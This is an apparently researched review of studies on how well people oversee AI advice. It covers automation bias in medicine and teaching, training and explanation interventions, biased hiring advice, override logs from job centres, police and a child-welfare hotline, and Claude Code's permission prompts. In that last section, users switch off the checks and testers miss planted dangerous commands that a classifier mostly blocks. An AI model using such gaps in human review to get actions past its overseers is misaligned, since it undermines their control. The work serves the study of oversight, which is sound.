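In an often-cited experiment, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and that 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. The share fell from 81.3 to 24.8 per cent among moderately experienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the very experienced. Experience therefore helped mainly when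 the suggestion was wrong, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of those cases wrong.

Later studies found similar differences in other kinds of work. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback on X-rays lowered students' accuracy by 9.6 per cent and qualified radiographers' by 4.3 per cent. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested decisions about tutoring. A wrong AI label led tutors to a wrong answer 66.0 per cent of the time and laypeople 75.5 per cent of the time. The two groups did not differ significantly without AI suggestions, so the tutors' advantage may have been in resisting bad advice rather than in the task itself. That advantage disappeared when the AI added written reasoning to its label.

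*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a much larger effect for 20 radiology residents who assessed written breast-imaging cases. The odds of automation bias were about a tenth as high among the more senior residents (odds ratio 0.09), but the sample is too small to estimate the size of the effect precisely.

Expertise probably helps because it makes checking easier. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify independently, and that junior trainees and non-specialists agree more often with wrong outputs. If that explanation is right, experts should lose their advantage on cases they also find hard to check.

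### The heart-sound experiment

Experience did not measurably help participants catch an AI's errors in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026). The paper calls its 48 participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students; another 19 were residents and 11 were experienced doctors. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from the AI, which they were told had been 96 per cent accurate in validation.

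The recordings came in four blocks of ten, half of them normal and half abnormal. The researchers edited the AI's advice so that it was right 90 per cent of the time in the first block, then 60, 50 and finally 0 per cent. In the last block they also paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording, as an extra sign of malfunction. Participants got no feedback on the right answers, so they could notice the decline only by comparing the advice with what they heard and saw.

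Participants' average accuracy fell from 81.45 per cent in the first block to 58.33 per cent in the last. There were only two possible answers and the AI always gave the wrong one in the last block, so participants must have accepted its answer in about 42 per cent of those cases. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned the falling reliability unprompted, and 18 reported it when the researchers asked explicitly about changes in the system.

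Half of the participants, chosen at random, had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's advice and could then revise their answer. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing. Buçinca and colleagues had found in 2021 that it can reduce over-reliance, but it didn't help here. In the last block, this group's final answers were right 52.08 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 64.58 per cent for the group that saw the advice first. The cognitive forcing group's initial answers were still about as accurate as at the start, but its members then gave up right answers in favour of wrong advice.

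Their ratings suggest this was because they doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Confidence in their own first answers had dropped significantly by the third block, but trust in the AI did not drop significantly until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the figure of 96 per cent encouraged this. The figure came from published results for a real system of this kind, but within minutes it no longer described the AI the participants were using. A recruiter who has read a vendor's accuracy report could make the same mistake after the software or the applicants change.

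Cognitive forcing may also reduce the benefit of correct AI advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues) cites research in which suggestions improved physicians' accuracy when given early but had little effect once the physicians had formed a hypothesis.

Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight. The person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. Participants missed the first standard in the first block, where they would have scored 90 per cent by accepting everything. They missed the second standard in the other three blocks, where they did better than the failing AI but worse than people working without it. *Human oversight of AI*, an In-Mind overview for general readers, explains the first failure with an imaginary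 diagnostic system that is right in 90 per cent of cases and doctors who are right in 80 per cent. The doctors have little basis for telling which of the system's answers to reject.

Neither work experience nor self-assessed skill changed the results. But with only 11 experienced doctors, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit of experience. The mismatched pictures appeared only in the block where all the advice was wrong, so the researchers can't separate the effect of the pictures from that of the wrong advice. The blocks also came in a fixed order, so tiredness could have affected the results. The study tested domain knowledge only by comparing participants who already differed in it. Participants received no training on AI in general or on how this system might fail.

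### Training in AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested general AI training more strictly, with 44 physicians in Pakistan. They had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. In mid-2025 they had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

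Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only three of the six recommendations in the flawed advice were wrong, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70 per cent of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some never saw the errors.

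Twenty hours of training did not make these doctors immune to wrong advice. It may still have helped them, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* also lacked an untrained group. Its physicians scored 71.4 per cent with a language model and 42.6 per cent without one. The study concludes that physicians need AI education, but all of its participants received that education, and only their access to the model varied. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it.

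Comparisons of trained and untrained people come from schools. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned final-year high school students to a control group or to a group that read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. The students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong, and adopted 52.1 per cent of the wrong ones. Reading the text did not significantly reduce this share, and according to a University of Warwick summary of the study, students who had read it ignored more of the correct recommendations. The text seems to have made students warier of ChatGPT without making them better at telling when it was wrong.

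Clerc and colleagues had more success with a two-hour workshop for pupils aged about 13 to 15. The workshop covered how language models work and why fluent answers can be wrong, and pupils spent part of the time practising. They received a goal and a ready-made prompt, predicted whether the prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, evaluated the answer and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later they used a chatbot to solve six science problems, each with a suggested prompt. Three of the prompts left out important information.

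The 76 pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5 per cent of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7 per cent for the control group of 40 pupils who had not. They accepted nearly as large a share of the complete prompts as the control group did, so they had not simply become suspicious of everything. After accepting an incomplete prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2 per cent of the time, compared with 27.9 per cent for the control group. Their final answers were modestly better than the control group's.

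These results are weaker evidence than a randomised trial would give, because the researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test. The workshop also taught almost exactly what the test measured. Pupils practised spotting incomplete prompts in other subjects and were then given incomplete prompts in science. The workshop was therefore closer to training in one system's failures than to a general course, which may be why it worked where a text on ChatGPT's limits did not. The result fits the advice in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) that public agencies should train officials in how to make decisions instead of merely familiarising them with a tool. Neither school study tested how a caseworker or a doctor would respond to the same teaching.

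### Explanations and warnings

A system can also give reviewers information about each output as it appears, usually an explanation. Spitzer and colleagues tested three forms of advice from OpenAI's language model GPT-4 on 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI, and the others received a diagnosis alone, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

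| Form of advice | AI's diagnosis right | Radiologists followed it when right | Radiologists followed it when wrong | Accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 90.1% | 30.6% | +5.0 points, not significant |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 87.7% | 80.0% | +2.5 points, not significant |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 90.8% | 30.4% | +12.2 points |

The columns on following the advice cover cases in which the diagnosis and its explanation were both right or both wrong.

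Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians recognise the AI's errors. Their figures support this only in comparison with the list, which led radiologists to accept most wrong diagnoses. Radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses as often with step-by-step reasoning as with the diagnosis alone. Part of the gain came from the AI being right more often when it reasoned in steps. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but it was no longer significant in the cases where all three forms of advice were equally right or wrong. The radiologists found all three about equally helpful, so asking them would not have revealed the problem with the list.

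Other explanations did little to help people detect errors. When Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians predictions from a systematically biased AI, the clinicians were right 61.7 per cent of the time without explanations and 63.9 per cent with them. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that the difference was not statistically significant. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that a richer presentation of the advice led people to follow more of the correct advice (77.4 per cent, up from 67.8) but override less of the wrong advice (35.4 per cent, down from 43.8). By the standard formula, d′, which measures how well people distinguished correct advice from wrong advice, was low with both the plainer presentation (about 0.3) and the richer one (about 0.4).

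In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), the type of explanation that misled people most often depended on whether they had experience with AI. For people without experience it was written explanations, with 73.3 per cent switching to a wrong suggestion. For experienced people it was bar charts, at 59.0 per cent. The experienced participants were also slightly less willing to accept a correct suggestion when their own first answer was wrong.

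According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that explanations prevent people from blindly accepting advice only if they make checking it easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. A transcript beside a job applicant's score would meet this condition, because the recruiter could quickly see if the software had garbled an answer. Plausible reasoning about the applicant's fit would meet it only if the recruiter had something to compare it with.

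Checking takes even less effort when an AI accurately signals doubt, because the reviewer knows where to look. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested this with 110 people and several versions of an AI. Four versions were equally accurate, at 66 per cent, but differed in how well their stated confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. People reached 67 per cent accuracy with the version whose confidence carried no information, and 78 per cent with the version whose confidence separated right from wrong almost perfectly. They also reached 78 per cent with a fifth version, which had equally informative confidence but was right only 55 per cent of the time.

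Warnings helped trained doctors as well. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial with 72 physicians with AI training, six cases and deliberate errors in three of ChatGPT's recommendations. The treatment group saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating derived from three other language models and shown with a traffic light. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

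The trial can't show which of the two cues worked. The heart-sound experiment gives some reason to think it was the traffic light, since a general accuracy figure did not protect participants there. The result may also overstate how well the method works. Other models have a good chance of spotting an error that a researcher has planted in ChatGPT's answer, but they may make the same mistakes that ChatGPT makes on its own, and then the light would be green for a wrong diagnosis.

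### Laboratory conditions

Errors were far more common in these experiments than in most systems an organisation would keep using. Half of the advice was wrong in the maths puzzles, in the heart-sound experiment as a whole, and for the physicians in Pakistan who received flawed advice. A recruiter whose software is wrong in 5 per cent of cases has less reason to check it. People also tend to try harder when they know researchers are studying them. For both reasons, the experiments may overstate how many errors reviewers catch at work.

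Other features of the experiments may have had the opposite effect. The participants in the heart-sound study had no vital signs, no patient to examine and no colleague to ask, and any of these might have exposed a wrong answer. No patient would suffer if they were careless. They also had 40 recordings in which to notice a collapse that might happen in a hospital over months, or after one bad software update. The training studies were short too. Clerc and colleagues tested their pupils two days after the workshop, so the results don't show whether the habit of questioning a prompt would last a school term.

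## Experiments on whether reviewers are willing to check and intervene

Flagging a doubtful diagnosis helps only if the doctor is willing to check it and change it. Experiments have found that recruiters make less effort when their AI is good, that teachers correct an AI's harsh grade less fully than a colleague's, and that hiring and banking professionals follow discriminatory advice as often as fair advice. There is much weaker evidence on how pay and accountability affect reviewers' willingness to check and intervene.

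### Less effort with a better AI

In an earlier field experiment, Dell'Acqua gave professional recruiters AI systems of different quality to help assess job applications. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and assessed applications less accurately than those with the worse AI. The effort model predicts this behaviour, because checking is seldom worth the effort when errors are rare. Dell'Acqua assigned the AI systems at random, so the difference in effort came from the AI and not from the recruiters' characters.

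Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky later found that people made less effort after a confident AI prediction, which is consistent with this result. But their finding concerns how confident the AI appears in a single case, not how good it is overall, so it isn't a replication.

Employers can try to counter the drop in effort by telling reviewers that the AI makes mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026), 93 per cent of people who were warned said afterwards that they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6 per cent of those who were not. However, the two groups' estimates of how often the AI erred did not differ significantly. The percentages are also self-reported, and people who have just been told about errors may be more willing to say they noticed some.

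### Correcting an obvious mistake

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested teachers with a grading error so easy to see that knowledge should hardly have mattered. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a pupil's exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10 and a checklist marking each of the five answers as correct or incorrect. The fair grade was 8 in the harsh version, where four answers were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where only one was. Some teachers, chosen at random, read that a colleague had proposed the grade, and the others read that an AI had. Each teacher then gave the grade they thought the exercise deserved.

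The researchers measured the distance between that grade and the fair one. In the harsh version, teachers ended up an average of 1.386 points away when they believed they were correcting a colleague and 1.586 when they believed they were correcting an AI. After the researchers adjusted for the teachers' subject, county and personal characteristics, the difference was 0.302 points (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 0.10 to 0.50). The reported 22 per cent is this adjusted difference divided by 1.386. The unadjusted averages differ by about 14 per cent.

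The 22 per cent figure therefore means that the AI label left the pupil's grade about a third of a point further from the right one, on a scale of ten. It doesn't mean that 22 per cent fewer teachers intervened, or that they missed 22 per cent more errors.

Measuring distance also shows why a reviewer can be ready to intervene and still not intervene well. A teacher who raised the 5 to a 6 would count as having overridden the AI, but the pupil's score would still be two points too low. Even when the 5 was labelled as a colleague's, the average teacher corrected only about half of the three-point error, although the checklist made the correct score clear.

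In the lenient version, the AI label made no significant difference, but the confidence interval (about −0.63 to 0.41 points) is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one in the harsh version. Under either label, teachers ended up further from the fair grade in the lenient version (about 1.9 points) than in the harsh one (about 1.5). They may have disliked marking a pupil down to 2. In comments at the end of the survey, some wrote that grading has to allow for illness, learning difficulties or a hard life at home. Teachers with those concerns may have thought a grade was right when the researchers counted it as too generous.

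Goulas and colleagues attribute the result for harsh grades mainly to teachers' belief that the AI was competent, and partly to their belief that it was responsible for its decisions. The evidence for this explanation is weak, and weaker than the evidence that the label affected grades. The researchers asked about these beliefs after the teachers had graded, and the teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions.

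### Fair and discriminatory advice

Hiring and lending decisions are less clear-cut than a marked exercise, and reviewers' own preferences can influence them more. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran a large experiment to test whether professionals would resist an AI that favoured one sex and one nationality (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*).

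The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to serve as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they received a loan, saw it triple in value and decided how much to pay back. The researchers then trained AI models to predict from personal characteristics who would do well. The discriminatory models, which the researchers call "generic", used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The fair models used neither characteristic.

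Next, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. They saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. About a third decided alone, a third had advice from a fair AI and a third had advice from a discriminatory one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

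This warning had no measurable effect on how much the professionals relied on the AI. They followed discriminatory advice as often as fair advice. They may not have minded taking part in discrimination, or they may not have noticed the difference between the two kinds of AI, since they later rated both as equally fair. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and asking the professionals would have revealed little, because those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it.

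Published accounts differ on how far the professionals followed the AI. The EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), an early summary by the team behind the study, states that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", in line with their discriminatory preferences. The Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) instead emphasises that they followed both kinds of AI equally, and warns that human oversight may perpetuate discrimination.

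The final report's estimates show that the early summary was closer to the truth about how much professionals relied on the AI. Even when the AI most strongly preferred one applicant, professionals chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The advice still had some influence, since a better grade from the AI raised an applicant's chances even after the researchers accounted for the applicant's characteristics.

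The early summary's claim about preferences needs more qualification. Before the task, the professionals stated what kind of applicant they favoured. These preferences predicted their choices, but for the most part about equally well with a fair AI, a discriminatory AI or no AI. If the professionals had accepted only the advice that matched their preferences, those preferences should have predicted their choices better when they had an AI. They seem mostly to have made the choices they would have made without one.

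Gaudeul and colleagues cite other research that did find selective reliance. Selten and colleagues reported that police officers followed AI advice when it matched their professional intuition. Jussupow and colleagues found that only evaluators who were aware of gender stereotypes in society relied less on a gender-biased AI. Their own awareness made these evaluators more willing to resist a biased system, which the warning in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did not do for its participants.

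Even weak reliance on a discriminatory AI changed whom professionals chose. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. Both the fair AI and the discriminatory AI, which favoured men, reduced this tendency. The final report's executive summary reports that the discriminatory AI led to a bias against women, but the more detailed analysis shows this reversal among male professionals, with a less pronounced effect on female professionals. The discriminatory AI also made professionals less likely to choose Italian applicants. The fair AI did not remove German professionals' bias against Italians.

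Ignoring the AI did not make the professionals good overseers either. The table compares the average result of the applicants they chose with what they would have got by always following the AI.

| Task | Without AI | With discriminatory AI | If always followed | With fair AI | If always followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring (correct sums) | 59.1 | 59.9 | 64.8 | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Lending (units repaid) | 109.1 | 109.8 | 119.8 | 107.2 | 114.9 |

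Without AI, the professionals did no better than random selection. The AI's advantage may be somewhat overstated because the researchers did not test the models on a separate set of applicants. But the study shows that people who are willing to depart from an AI's advice can do so in the wrong cases. The professionals rejected a great deal of useful advice, and the discriminatory AI still influenced their choices.

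In a 2023 working paper, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also wrongly treated the predictions as independent of their own information. A hospital might mistake their disagreement with the AI for vigilance, when some of it came from poor reasoning about evidence.

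### Loyalty to the employer

After the experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals, nine Italians and four Germans. The interviewees repeated part of the task while thinking aloud and then saw how the AI had reached its recommendation. Seven of them, all Italian, later joined group workshops.

The interviewees generally put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy. One German participant, asking whose perspective the AI should take, said that "a bank is there to make money, not to help people." Another said that whether to favour applicants with certain characteristics depended on company policy.

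The commitment these people had was to their employer. A recruiter with that attitude may work hard to catch errors that cost the company money but do nothing about an error that hurts only the applicant. Such a recruiter would not meet Sterz and colleagues' condition of fitting intentions.

Clear company policies on resisting discrimination could also help applicants. In the full sample, 71 per cent said their company had a diversity policy. Yet most interviewees did not know whether their employer had any organised way of preventing discrimination, especially by AI systems. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. One described a workplace where staff could depart from an AI's credit recommendation if they had a good reason, such as a conversation with the customer.

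Some apparent unwillingness may therefore be uncertainty about what the employer wants. The interviews can't show how common this is, because the 13 interviewees were volunteers from a sample of 1,411. They were also explaining choices they made in a simulated task, where nobody's job or loan was at stake.

### Choice and felt responsibility

A reviewer who feels responsible for an outcome has a reason to check it. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a screen's design affects that feeling. In the study, 274 online participants oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten short flights. In each flight the drone ran into trouble, and participants had seven seconds to choose one of the actions offered or reject them all.

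The screen always listed six actions, but an AI greyed out those it classified as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants could choose from six, four, two or one of the actions. In the first nine flights, the right action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants had experienced at least one bad outcome before answering questions about responsibility.

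Participants who could select only one action felt less responsible than each of the groups that could select two, four or six. They also felt that they had known less about the situation and had done less to cause the crash. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among the other three groups.

Participants who had only a single action also decided faster and made better decisions in the first nine flights, because the AI had already excluded every wrong action. A company could therefore use this design to make its results safer, but leave its overseers feeling that the results are not their concern. Faas and colleagues also note that designers may be tempted to add a useless second option, which Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, so that overseers feel responsible.

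Participants could always reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. Rejecting everything could not save the drone, so this low rate doesn't show that they were unwilling to intervene. The study measured how people felt after a crash but did not test whether those who felt more responsible would have checked the AI more carefully or stopped it sooner.

People may also hand responsibility to the system when they have a free choice. Gaudeul and colleagues cite a study by Ghasemaghaei and Kordzadeh (2024), which found that decision-makers do not necessarily feel guilty when they go along with a biased algorithm. The researchers attribute this to obedience to authority, in which people pass responsibility for a wrong act to whoever directed it.

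### Pay and accountability

Employers can reward careful review more easily than they can change a reviewer's conscience. The Joint Research Centre's experiment, reported by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, offered participants money for good decisions. Human resources staff earned four units for each sum that one of the applicants they had hired got right, and bankers earned whatever one of their borrowers paid back. A hundred units were worth €4.30.

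With these rewards, the professionals earned no more with AI advice than without it. Based on the averages in the table, a recruiter who always followed the discriminatory AI would have earned about 84 cents more, and a banker about 43 cents more. These sums may have been too small to prompt much thought. The professionals also told the interviewers that they had lacked feedback on their own and the AI's performance, so they had little chance to discover that following its advice would earn them more.

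The reward could even have worked against fairness. It depended only on how well the chosen applicant performed, and the discriminatory AI predicted performance better than the fair one did, so a professional who wanted to earn as much as possible had good reason to follow the discriminatory advice. An employer who pays for accurate hiring decisions but also expects fair ones may create the same conflict.

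Goulas and colleagues gave €0.50 to charity for every completed survey, whatever grade the teacher entered, so they did not pay for accuracy. Teachers also did not have to defend their grades to a pupil or a head teacher. A real complaint from a parent might have made some teachers more careful about a harsh mark, or more inclined to use the AI's grade to justify their own.

Neither experiment compared people who had a reward or had to justify themselves with people who didn't, so neither can measure how much pay or accountability adds to effort. Dell'Acqua's experiment comes closer to showing that incentives matter, because a better AI reduces the benefit of checking. But it varied the AI's quality and not the recruiters' pay, so it doesn't show how large a bonus would restore their effort.

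### Years in the job

Researchers can randomly assign reviewers an AI, a label or a screen, but not years of service, so it is hard to tell whether long service makes overseers more or less willing to intervene. Experienced staff also differ from newcomers in age, rank and training, and those who disliked reviewing may have left years ago.

Comparisons between more and less experienced people don't clearly show whether experience protects them. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, the harm from a better AI came mainly from the more experienced recruiters. Among the Greek teachers, the AI label on a harsh grade had a clear effect on those younger than 51 and no significant effect on older ones, but the confidence intervals for the two age groups overlapped, and years of teaching made no significant difference.

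Experience in a profession is also different from experience overseeing an AI. The Greek teachers had taught for about 20 years on average, but each judged only one exercise in the experiment. The recruiters and bankers judged 12 pairs of applicants, and the drone overseers watched ten flights of 40 seconds. By contrast, someone who has reviewed the same system for three years has seen it be right thousands of times, and may know what happened to a colleague who overrode it.

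## Records of reviewers at work

The software that reviewers use usually stores each output, the reviewer's decision and the time between the two. Researchers, journalists and companies have used these records to study job-centre clerks, police officers, doctors and programmers who had worked with the same system for months or years. In most of these records, reviewers approved nearly everything. The main exception is a child-welfare hotline in the United States, where staff often went against scores that were wrong.

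### What a log can show

The override rate is the easiest figure to obtain because it requires only the system's output and the final decision. But it depends on the rules as well as the reviewer. If staff may raise a score but not lower it, some of their disagreements appear in the log as agreement.

The time a reviewer spends on a case limits how much they can have checked. A reviewer who spends one second on a medical file cannot have read it. A long time is weaker evidence, because a file can stay open while the reviewer answers the phone.

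What happens after an override could show whether the reviewer was right, but organisations usually see only the outcome of the option chosen. An employer usually doesn't learn how a rejected applicant would have performed, and a hotline that decides against visiting a family may never learn what the visit would have found. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so a log that ends with the reviewer's decision is not enough to assess it.

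### Job centres, police and health insurance

The best-known figures date from before 2025 and describe systems that have since changed or disappeared. In 2014 Polish job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. A computer calculated the profile from an interview, and the clerk could change it. Clerks did so in 0.58 per cent of cases, according to official data publicised by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Critics attributed the low rate to lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. Each cause calls for a different remedy, and no one can tell from the override rate which mattered most. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal found fault with the legal basis for the profiling in 2018, and the government abolished it the following year.

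Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, the software proposes a risk level, and the level determines how much protection the woman receives. Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the proposed level in about 95 per cent of cases. Officers could raise the level but not lower it, so the 95 per cent includes any cases in which they only thought it too high. Wrongly accepting a low level put a woman's life at risk, while raising it meant extra work for colleagues. The Interior Ministry introduced VioGén 2 in January 2025, and the 95 per cent figure may not apply to it.

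The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Software had already flagged treatments that did not match Cigna's list of accepted diagnoses, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches. Cigna replied that the process covered common, inexpensive tests and that nobody went without care, because the review took place after treatment. Policyholders sued, and in 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the case proceed.

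Cigna's doctors were trained to judge claims, but 1.2 seconds per claim is too short to open a patient's file, so their review was nominal even if every rejection was correct. The Polish and Spanish figures are harder to interpret because nobody recorded how many of the accepted profiles and risk levels were wrong.

### The child-welfare hotline

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses a software fault to compare how call screeners treated correct and incorrect risk scores. The screeners, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses administrative records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool rated any child on the call at 18 or above for the risk of removal from home, the screen marked an investigation as mandatory,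 and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

The county later discovered that database queries had been returning zeros for some of the tool's inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues could therefore compare the score on the screen with the score the tool should have shown. They excluded calls the law required the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation, which left 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017.

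The screeners took the tool into account. They still chose about 45 per cent of calls for investigation, but they chose different ones. Among the calls that should have carried the mandatory label, the share they sent for investigation rose from 58 per cent before the tool to 71 per cent after it.

When the screen showed the mandatory label, reviewers ordered an investigation in 66 per cent of cases and overrode the label in the rest, even though they needed approval to do so. When the label appeared only because of the fault, they ordered an investigation in 57 per cent of cases.

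The difference was larger when the displayed score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners sent almost 60 per cent of those with underestimated scores for investigation, compared with around 30 per cent of the others. The investigations tended to support the screeners' decisions. In that range, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores had been underestimated, and for 15 per cent of the rest.

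The screeners could get these results without noticing the fault. They had heard the call and could open the administrative records, where the information missing from the score was still correct. They had also learned to assess calls before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both probably helped, and ask whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well. A Polish clerk who doubted a profile had much less independent information to check it against, because the profile came from the interview the clerk had just conducted.

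This is good evidence that reviewers don't always just approve, but it has limits. "Wrong" here means different from the tool's own corrected score. A child with a corrected score of 17 might well have needed a visit, so the 57 per cent is not an error rate. Most of the faulty scores were close to the correct ones, and when a displayed score was too high, screeners noticeably corrected for it only in the highest range. The researchers could not vary access to records, training or the need for approval, so their explanation is a plausible guess. The data also cover only the first 17 months with the tool, which may be too early for familiarity to have made the screeners less careful.

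### Permission prompts for AI agents

Newer records come from programmers who supervise AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run commands and change files on a user's computer. By default, it originally asked permission first. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

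*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents. Users are evidently willing to say no to the agent. However, they may reject a sound plan because of taste or a change of mind, so the gap doesn't measure how much more carefully they read plans.

Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had at some point switched off the permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

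A 97 per cent approval rate could be close to ideal, because most commands are harmless. To find out whether people would stop a harmful one, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a plainly dangerous command. The testers rejected it in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. A classifier, a second AI system that checks each action before it runs, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

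The danger was meant to be obvious, so the testers more likely missed it through lack of attention than lack of knowledge. Working in a test environment, with no code of their own to lose, may have made them less attentive. The share they caught fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may explain the fall, but people who click quickly also get through more requests, and they may have been careless from the start.

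Anthropic published these figures to justify making the classifier the default from 14 August 2026. It doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier stopped harmless commands in the experiment, so readers can't calculate d′ for either. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. However, users chose their own settings and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to systems in live use.

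A low rejection rate can also hide a change in how people supervise. An earlier Anthropic study, summarised in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, found that experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more. The interruptions suggest that some were watching the work as a whole and stepping in when something seemed wrong, even though their approvals alone would make them look inattentive.

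### Reviewing code under a production target

A programmer who wants to change shared software submits a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before the change becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer.

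By April 2026 the company was handling 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
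| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

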